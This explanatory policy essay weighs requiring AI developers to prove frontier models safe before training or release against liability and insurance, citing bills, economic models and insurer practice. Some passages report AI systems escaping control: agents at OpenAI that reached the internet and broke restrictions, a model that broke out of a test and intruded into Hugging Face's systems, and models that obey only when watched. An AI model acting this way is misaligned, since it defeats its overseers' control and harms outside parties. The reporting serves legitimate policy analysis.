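# The case for requiring AI developers to prove safety before proceeding, and how well it holds up

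## What does it mean to require proof of safety first?

Requiring proof of safety first means forbidding developers to train, use or release a powerful AI system until they have shown that it is safe enough. Software companies have mostly worked under the opposite rule, where they sell what they like and courts or regulators step in once somebody shows that a product does harm. Some researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress want to reverse that rule for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers make these models by running an enormous amount of computation over text, images and other data. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's sponsor.

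Advocates of requiring proof of safety are mainly worried about catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or very large economic loss, up to human extinction. For example, an AI system might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. By "proof", advocates generally mean evidence good enough to satisfy a regulator, which is closer to the legal sense of the word than the mathematical one. Nobody can show with certainty that a bridge or a vaccine is safe, so a rule that demanded certainty would amount to a ban. Much of the disagreement is about how good the evidence has to be and what happens when it falls short.

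### Burdens, standards and defaults

For example, suppose a company has designed a crib with a new hinge on its folding side, and the question is whether the hinge can give way and trap a child.

The burden of production is the duty to provide evidence on that question. If the company bears it, the company pays a laboratory to open and close the hinge 10,000 times and gives the regulator the results. If the regulator bears it, the regulator has to buy a crib and run the test itself.

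The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. Suppose the crib's plastic hinge passes its laboratory tests, but plastics of this kind sometimes turn brittle after two hot summers, and nobody has tested this one for that long. The crib stays off the market if the company bears the burden, and goes on sale if the regulator does. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the default, meaning the outcome when neither side has made its case, is different.

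The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the side with the burden of proof can win. Courts use "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high and the evidence is thin. Let *p* be the regulator's confidence, after reviewing all the evidence, that the crib is safe, and let *s* be the standard. If the company bears the burden, the crib goes on sale only if *p* is at least *s*. If the regulator bears it, the crib goes on sale unless the regulator's confidence that it is dangerous, 1 − *p*, is at least *s*. Suppose the standard is 95% and the regulator is 80% confident that the crib is safe. The crib is kept off the market if the company bears the burden, because 80% is less than 95%, but it goes on sale if the regulator does, because the regulator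 is only 20% confident that it is dangerous. At that standard, who bears the burden decides the outcome whenever *p* is between 5% and 95%. At a standard just over 50%, it decides the outcome only when *p* is close to 50%.

### Three demands

Applied to AI, these pieces combine into three demands of rising strength.

1. A duty to test and disclose. The developer must look for dangers and report what it finds, to the public or to an authority. It bears the burden of production and nothing more: it needs nobody's approval to go ahead.
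2. A government power to block on a showing of danger. An authority may stop a model if it can show that the model is dangerous. The authority bears the burden of persuasion, so a model goes ahead when the evidence is inconclusive.
3. No release without a showing of safety. The developer bears both burdens, so a model waits when the evidence is inconclusive.

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted versions of the duty to test and disclose. Their laws cover transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (developers' published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do about them), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

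An official may refuse a model either under a power to block it or under a rule that developers must first prove it safe. The two differ when the official does nothing. If an agency is understaffed, a power to block lets models through, while a requirement to approve each model holds them up, including the harmless ones. A power to block also tends to need a duty to test alongside it, because otherwise the agency has little evidence on which to base a decision.

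Each demand can apply at any of three points: before training, before the developer uses the model inside its own company, or before release to the public. At the first two points, the strongest demand is that developers not train a model, or not use it internally, until they have shown it is safe. A model can do damage before release, though release is the point most people think of first. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident made public in July 2026. By its account, more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders campaigns on the subject, but a rule that begins at release would not cover an incident of this kind. Hashim,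 Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment.

When a rule applies before training, the system does not exist yet, so the developer can offer only plans, security arrangements and evidence from earlier models. Two people who both want developers to "prove safety first" may have quite different rules in mind.

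### Affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the third demand in *Affirmative safety*. They use the term to mean that a developer must show that its activities keep risks below set thresholds, and may not rely on a lack of evidence of danger. They take the idea from older industries. Regulators often want affirmative evidence of safety from makers of infant cribs, and designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

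They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to explain why a clean record is not enough. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded seals in the shuttle's boosters. The design did not allow for this erosion, but those flights returned safely. Feynman argued that a fault nobody fully understands may be worse the next time. On this view, a developer that runs a few tests on a model and finds nothing alarming is in much the same position as the shuttle's managers.

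Under this scheme, regulators name the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers supply the evidence that they stay below it. This separates the political choice of how much risk the public should accept from the factual question of how much risk a particular system carries, which the developer has to answer.

The paper includes a table of example thresholds, three of which show the range:

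| Risk | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI leads to widespread, significant increases in discrimination, for instance in hiring or policing | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automation leads to an unexpected economic shock for which society has not prepared | 1 in 1,000 |

Wasil and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, a caveat they need because none of them comes with a time period. The reactor standard is a yearly rate, but 1 in 100,000 could mean per year, per model or for all time. As a yearly rate, it would be at the edge of the range called "occasional" on a scale the paper reproduces from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The commission reserves "incredible" for failures rarer than 1 in 10 million.

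The threshold for biological weapons also applies to one developer's practices at a time. Ten developers who each stayed just under it would together run a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The threshold for economic shock depends on whether society has prepared, which is up to governments and employers, and a developer could hardly vouch for them. The table also sets how small a risk must be without setting a standard of proof, meaning how sure the regulator must be that the risk is that small. Any legislature that adopted the scheme would have to settle all of this, and its choices could make the same table lenient or nearly impossible to satisfy.

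The paper is more concrete about the evidence itself, and it sorts technical evidence into three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, for instance when testers try to get it to give instructions for making a weapon. Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internal workings. One proposed test uses two models that give identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs. One was trained to follow instructions, and the other to follow them only while it infers that someone is watching. The developer must distinguish the two using only their internals. Developmental evidence concerns the training process, ideally with mathematical guarantees about what the process can produce.

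Wasil and colleagues add evidence about the company: how well it guards its models against theft, how seriously its staff take safety, and whether it could react fast in an emergency. A developer would combine all this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People disagree about whether any developer could meet such thresholds.

They contrast their approach with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. The framework advises developers to stop when catastrophic risks are present, but that advice applies only after somebody has found the danger. Affirmative safety would hold a developer back until it had made its case for safety.

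Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI applied the same principle earlier and in a stricter setting. In *Taking control*, first issued with Wasil ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Miotti (2025) proposes "gating critical experiments", which would require companies to present affirmative evidence of safety before they develop systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Miotti objects to responsible scaling policies, safety frameworks under which a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities as they grow, because they presume a model is safe until auditors show that it is dangerous.

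Miotti also wants a worldwide cap on training at 10²⁴ operations, which only a single international consortium could exceed. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model starts a hundred times higher, so no private company could build such a model under Miotti's plan, whatever evidence of safety it presented.

### Who is asking for what

Public appeals mix these demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at most kinds of mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories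 want safety shown to a very high standard before development. They also want public consent, which safety evidence alone cannot provide.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, repeats both conditions and covers more kinds of AI. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former White House adviser Steve Bannon and 313 organisations. They want highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable to be reviewed before development, by overseers with real authority to prohibit them. They want chatbots to be tested before release, "like drugs", for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts. The comparison suggests that developers would have to show their chatbots are safe, since a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell. But the wording is weaker, because it requires tests without naming a result that a chatbot must reach.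 In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, presented alongside the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. That is evidence of broad sympathy, but not of what standard of proof those voters had in mind.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled a more detailed version in a bill on 23 September 2026. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Firms would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

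The bill therefore applies the third demand to advanced AI in general, but it goes beyond all three for superintelligence, because no evidence of safety would lift the ban. Sanders and Casar count as superintelligence any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so a regulator who read "broad range" loosely might apply the ban to models already in use.

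Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, fears superintelligence and wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, but he has not endorsed the bill. He praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

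The newest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, by Hamza Chaudhry, dated 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The institute's summary does not specify whether inconclusive tests would block a system, so the Act could belong with either of the two stronger demands. One hint is that in June 2024 the institute asked Congress to require developers to prove that their systems are suitable for release, and to let auditors prohibit release over a significant "unresolved" risk. Under that wording, a serious doubt that the developer had not resolved would be enough to block a model's release. Other bills now in Congress would give a new regulator the power to block dangerous models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval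 before release, as Hashim and colleagues report.

There are several arguments for putting the burden on developers. Some harms may be irreversible, and liability and insurance may fail when a loss exceeds what any company could pay. Developers know their systems best, while a regulator may be unable to show danger until someone has been harmed. Nobody fully understands how trained models work, and AI products may spread too fast for anyone to correct the harm afterwards. Voluntary commitments may not hold, competition may make even careful developers less careful, and some developers give alarming estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Critics answer that no developer could supply the proof, and that the requirement would cost too much or let less careful rivals take the lead. The arguments for the burden do not all support the same demand. For instance, developers' better evidence is a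 good reason to make them test and disclose, but keeping a model off the market because of doubt about its safety needs a further argument.

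## Does the risk of irreversible harm justify waiting for proof?

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model of doubtful safety can make two mistakes. If it refuses a safe model, the public goes without it for a time, but the regulator can reverse the decision the next year. Approving a dangerous model may cause permanent harm, and no later compensation makes up for mass deaths. Advocates of holding such models back conclude that a regulator should refuse them while the evidence is unclear, because it can correct a mistaken refusal.

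### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out in 1974 when this reasoning is sound. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but a government that leaves it alone can still build later. Claude Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk, because averages leave out the chance of learning more before deciding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step "quasi-option value".

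Suppose a new technology yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a permanent loss of 150. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3 on average, so a regulator who had to decide once and for all would approve it. But if the regulator could learn whether the technology is safe by waiting one period, it would release it only if it is safe, with one period of benefits left. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, which is better than releasing it now even though waiting gives up half the benefits.

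The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Release now | Wait one period | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 150; waiting reveals the truth | 3 | 9 | Wait |
| Recall is possible, so the loss is only 10; waiting reveals the truth | 17 | 9 | Release |
| Loss of 150; waiting reveals nothing | 3 | 0 | Release |
| Loss of 150; waiting reveals half of all dangers | 3 | 1.5 | Release |
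| Loss of 200; waiting reveals nothing | −2 | 0 | Refuse |

If waiting reveals nothing, the regulator faces the same risk a period later for half the benefit, and the expected value of release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6. It would then refuse and get 0, which is worse than releasing the technology at the start. The case for waiting therefore requires both irreversible harm and a real prospect of learning. With a loss of 150, a period of testing is worth the delay only if it catches more than 60% of dangerous technologies.

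If the loss is 200, the argument against release is simpler because release loses more than it gains on average. The regulator should refuse it even if it will never learn more.

The same arithmetic gives a standard of proof. With a loss of 150, waiting to learn the truth is better whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 16, so the regulator should be about 94% sure that a release is safe before approving it. With a loss of 1,500, it should be more than 99% sure.

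The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the investment. An AI release is often a matter of degree, since a company can start with a thousand users or a hundred million. Later economists argued that for such choices, expecting to learn more can be a reason to commit more now. For example, a firm that expects to learn next year's prices may want a bigger factory today. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the 1974 result also holds widely for choices of degree, and that the exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own result, but neither side disputes it for yes-or-no decisions.

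The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should commit resources to preserving the option to prevent it later. Regulators can give up more to preserve that option than it is worth. They can also preserve it with less burdensome measures than a ban, such as employing inspectors who know how to test a model and have the authority to stop it.

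Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes, because people fail to appreciate the expected harm from catastrophes and regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities to them. Unlike the option value argument, it does not depend on learning more while we wait, so it could justify holding back a technology when option value could not.

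### Economic models of dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to get rid of them. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

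A sector should switch once this condition holds:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output per year from the new technology, where the sector produces αQ_N with the new technology and Q_O with the old one. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology. The bracket contains a stuck sector's two losses, both discounted at the rate ρ. They are the old technology's output, which grows at the rate g_O, and the new technology's harm in excess of its benefits, (δ − α)Q_N, which grows at the rate g_N.

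Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average if it is coming. They also assume that half the affected sectors cannot switch back and that the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

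In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But the size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which is set at 4%. The model divides a year's net harm by the discount rate minus the growth rate (ρ − g_N), which multiplies that harm by about 71 at 2.6% growth and by 500 at 3.8%. The 60-year figure comes from a growth rate just below the point at which the model gives infinite values, so treating it as a forecast would be a mistake.

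Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use sector by sector or, failing that, keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They do not ask developers to prove anything. In their model, evidence about the risk arrives over time at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. They concede that early use may also be informative, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. If people learn about AI mostly by using it, a strict ban on use until safety is proven would cut off much of the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

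Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from use as well as from waiting. In their model, a developer may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, and nobody can scale the technology back down. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose based on its own information, and revises it as it learns. A developer may go slower than the cap but not faster, however confident it is. If it goes slower, it does so to keep the option of stopping in case of bad news, and the public also benefits from that caution.

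This comes close to making the developer wait for the regulator's agreement before each step. But the regulator in the model weighs expected benefits against expected harm, so it would allow a risky step if the expected benefits were large enough.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. Extinction is as irreversible as harm can be, but Jones's model has no learning. Society either adopts AI now or never does, so waiting has no option value. In one version, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking depends on γ, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

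| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the bottom two rows more plausible. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%, because money can make people only so much better off. Jones leaves out spending on safety, and notes that it may be best to delay AI until researchers have reduced the risk as far as they can.

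In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of a delay depends on how much safety research achieves during it. Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which adds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger one. A pause in training stops only the second, so a pause that produces no safety knowledge leaves people exposed to existing models for longer.

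Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In its worked example, humans have a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an 18-month sprint to systems that outperform top experts. Gan then considers a company that uses its computing power for safety research first and catches up on development afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

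The improvement depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates that if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, a company cannot keep the risk to roughly 1% a month without delaying more than a year. A legislature that ordered a pause but ignored how researchers used it could make matters worse.

### Risks of waiting

Sunstein, who is also a leading critic of precaution, attacks its strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). That version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. Every option creates risks, including doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every option and is "literally paralyzing". For example, a regulator that keeps a medical AI system off the market until its maker proves it safe creates a risk for patients, and could not prove that the delay was safe either.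 Refusals may also be harder to reverse than they look. The essay *Radical Optionality* warns that governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules, though it argues for building the capacity to govern AI now.

The option value argument still holds despite this objection, because it does not require regulators to avoid every risk. The worked example already counts the losses from delay, and in three of its five cases the regulator should release the technology at once. But the objection refutes the claim that doubt must always count against going ahead, so someone has to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks of waiting.

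Delayed cures are the hardest harm of waiting to dismiss, because the death of a patient waiting for a drug is irreversible too. In Jones's table, with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI would also halve the death rate. The increase is so large because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer in the way extra money does.

However, Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, and most proposals to wait for proof would only delay it. If AI would halve the death rate in the model, from 1% a year to 0.5%, a year's delay means that about 0.5% more of the population die. Jones treats a given chance of dying as equally bad whether one person dies or everyone does. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, plus a little more to make up for the lost growth. That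 is a modest reduction if the original risk is 5% or 10%, but it is impossible if the risk is only 0.1%.

A delay of forty years, the time Acemoglu and Lensman allow for full adoption in their slower-growth case, would mean extra deaths equal to about a fifth of the population. Their model measures benefits in output and does not count such deaths separately. Their remedy would help, since a government could allow AI in medicine early and keep it out of more dangerous fields. This is harder with a general-purpose model, which may be as useful to someone designing a pathogen as to a cancer researcher.

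Jones also observes that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth and so more reason to accept the risk. A regulator in a rich country might choose a delay that many people in poorer countries would reject.

### Tiny chances of enormous loss

Critics also argue that this reasoning could justify almost any restriction, as long as somebody imagines a large enough disaster. In the worked example, if the chance of danger is *p*, waiting for the truth beats release once the loss exceeds 10 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 1% chance, the loss has to exceed 990. At one in a million, it has to exceed about 10 million, which it does if it includes every future generation. Once the loss exceeds about 20 million, the regulator should refuse the technology even if there is nothing left to learn.

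Similarly, in Jones's model, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as future generations are given more weight, even if AI would bring infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving future generations more weight can instead raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all those future people would live longer. A calculation dominated by the distant future can therefore support extreme caution or extreme recklessness, depending on whether it assumes that AI will lower the death rate.

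In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein considers what to do when nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes, and he mentions AI as a possible case. A regulator might then follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But Sunstein warns that the rule has serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs of its own, or rule out large benefits and potential "miracles".

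Advocates have a good reply, which is that a rule can set a risk threshold, as Wasil and colleagues propose, instead of demanding zero risk. A danger remote enough to fall below the threshold would then not block development.

The other reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk. Such estimates may not deserve much trust, and experts disagree widely. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) cites research on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of experts' and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about 100. Two people who put the danger at 0.1% and 10% would make opposite decisions in the worked example. The charge of relying on tiny probabilities is fair against an advocate who would hold back AI over a one-in-a-billion risk, but not against one who puts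 the risk at 10%.

### A temporary hold

In the worked example, the regulator should hold the technology back even though it is 90% sure that the technology is safe. A regulator that could block only technologies shown to be dangerous could not do this, because nobody can show that this one is dangerous. The argument therefore supports the strongest demand, that developers show a system is safe before releasing it, for systems that could plausibly do permanent harm on a very large scale.

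The risk of irreversible harm justifies waiting for proof only while the regulator is still learning about the technology. After that, the regulator should weigh the expected benefits against the expected loss, and approve the technology if the benefits are greater or refuse it if the loss is. A law based on this argument would require testing during the wait and set a date for a final decision, so that doubt alone could not keep a system off the market forever. If a company can undo a harm by withdrawing or repairing its product, the argument gives no reason to require more than testing and disclosure.

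## Could liability and insurance do the job instead?

The usual alternative to requiring proof of safety is liability. A developer releases its model without prior approval, and if the model harms somebody, a court makes the developer pay. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even if no official inspects its products. Under negligence, the most common rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

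Courts can hold a company to a higher standard of care than its industry usually follows. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the tug lacked one. They argue that voluntary AI safety standards therefore already have some legal force, since a court may treat them as reasonable practice.

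### Liability compared with regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it may escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

A developer usually knows more than a regulator about what its model can do and what a safeguard would cost. Under liability, the developer can act on that knowledge without convincing anyone, while a less informed regulator may order a useless precaution or overlook a necessary one. In Shavell's analysis, superior private knowledge therefore favours liability. This is a difficulty for advocates of prior proof, who often cite developers' superior knowledge as a reason to put the burden of proof on them.

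Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine many products that would never have hurt anyone.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm might be unable to pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself and that using both is generally best. A regulator can set a minimum level of care for everyone, and the threat of lawsuits can push firms with unusually dangerous products to do more.

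An incident in July 2026 shows how a developer might avoid being sued. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent almost four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models, which had broken out of a test, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue. People who prefer liability to regulation therefore also have a reason to want a duty to test and disclose, because victims need the evidence to sue.

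### When a firm cannot pay

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that the developer can pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removes the risk would leave society $500 million better off but the developer $400 million worse off, so a developer that cares only about money will not buy it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance can't cover the harm it causes.

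More generally, the most such a firm will spend to remove a risk is

*p* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*)

where *p* is the chance of harm, *q* is the chance that victims sue successfully, *L* is the size of the harm and *A* is the most the firm can lose. Society would want it to spend up to *p* × *L*. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the developer in the example would spend no more than $50 million.

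The $100 billion may be too low for the largest developers. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Victims could never collect that much, because a valuation depends largely on future profits, which a disaster might wipe out. But the owners would still lose it, and with $900 billion at stake they would buy the $500 million precaution. Liability can therefore give a very valuable company more reason to prevent a trillion-dollar accident than the example suggests.

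It does much worse with disasters that are larger and rarer. The expected harm is $1 billion in every row of this table, so the precaution is always worth buying:

| Chance and size of harm | Expected loss of a firm with $100 billion to lose | Expected loss of a firm with $900 billion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion | $100 million | $900 million |
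| 1 in 100,000 chance of $100 trillion | $1 million | $9 million |

Liability also gives the weakest incentives to the firms with the least to lose. A start-up worth $1 billion would spend at most $1 million to prevent the trillion-dollar accident, and a large company could try to limit its liability in the same way by putting its riskiest work in a small subsidiary. Executives may care about more than money, and human extinction would kill them too, but liability law doesn't strengthen those reasons for caution.

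Compulsory insurance could in principle solve the problem, but only if somebody is willing to sell the policy. If the law made the developer insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion. An insurer that could verify the precaution would drop most of that premium, so the developer would save money by spending $500 million on the precaution.

### Why insurers struggle with AI

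Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always get between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all 10,000 rely on the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that it fails and causes every one of them that loss. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but if the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion at once.

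Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few shared models was the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers already advertised cover for many of the other threats, such as chatbots that invent facts. The comparison relies mostly on public materials, so it shows what insurers claim to cover, which may be more than they would actually pay for.

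Insurers also lack a record of past losses to set prices from. The claims Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also know far less than their customers about how those customers use AI, which makes it hard to charge careless ones more. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. According to Allen, generative AI failed three, including those for the largest possible loss and for unequal information.

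If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it. An insurer interested only in profit would therefore charge nothing for the risk of extinction, so even a policy with no upper limit would give the developer no reason to reduce that risk.

### What insurers are doing now

Many insurers have responded by leaving AI out of their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage, and the regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so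 a policyholder could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. AIG got permission to exclude generative AI but told regulators it had no current plans to do so. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

A smaller group of insurers sells cover designed for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays out when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as invented facts, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

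Developers can buy more cover, but far too little for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Another of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses in court. Even $300 million is only 0.03% of the harm in the example. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026).

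The exclusions are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Most of them apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, and insurers adopted them in response to lawsuits over things like defamation and copyright. But they do show that insurers cannot yet price AI risks that are far more familiar, so it is hard to believe they could price a catastrophe.

Insurers' exclusions for AI risks may be temporary. Insurers excluded computer attacks from ordinary policies before they built a separate market for them, which took about 20 years. But Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. A mature market for AI insurance might therefore pay victims without making developers much more careful.

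### Proposals to repair liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts award punitive damages when a small accident results from conduct that also risked an uninsurable disaster. These damages go beyond the victim's own loss, so the developer would pay for the larger risk before a disaster happened, while it still had the money.

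Suppose the carelessness that risks the $1 trillion disaster also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident. The developer's expected liability for the disaster is $900 million less than the expected harm. A punitive award of $9 billion after the smaller accident would make up the difference, because 0.1 × $9 billion = $900 million. The developer would then have good reason to buy the $500 million precaution.

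That award is 90 times the victims' losses. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so a court might cut most of it. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to persuade them or a legislature to drop that condition. Even then, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. The method also depends on smaller accidents that resemble the disaster. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control, nobody would have grounds to sue before the disaster.

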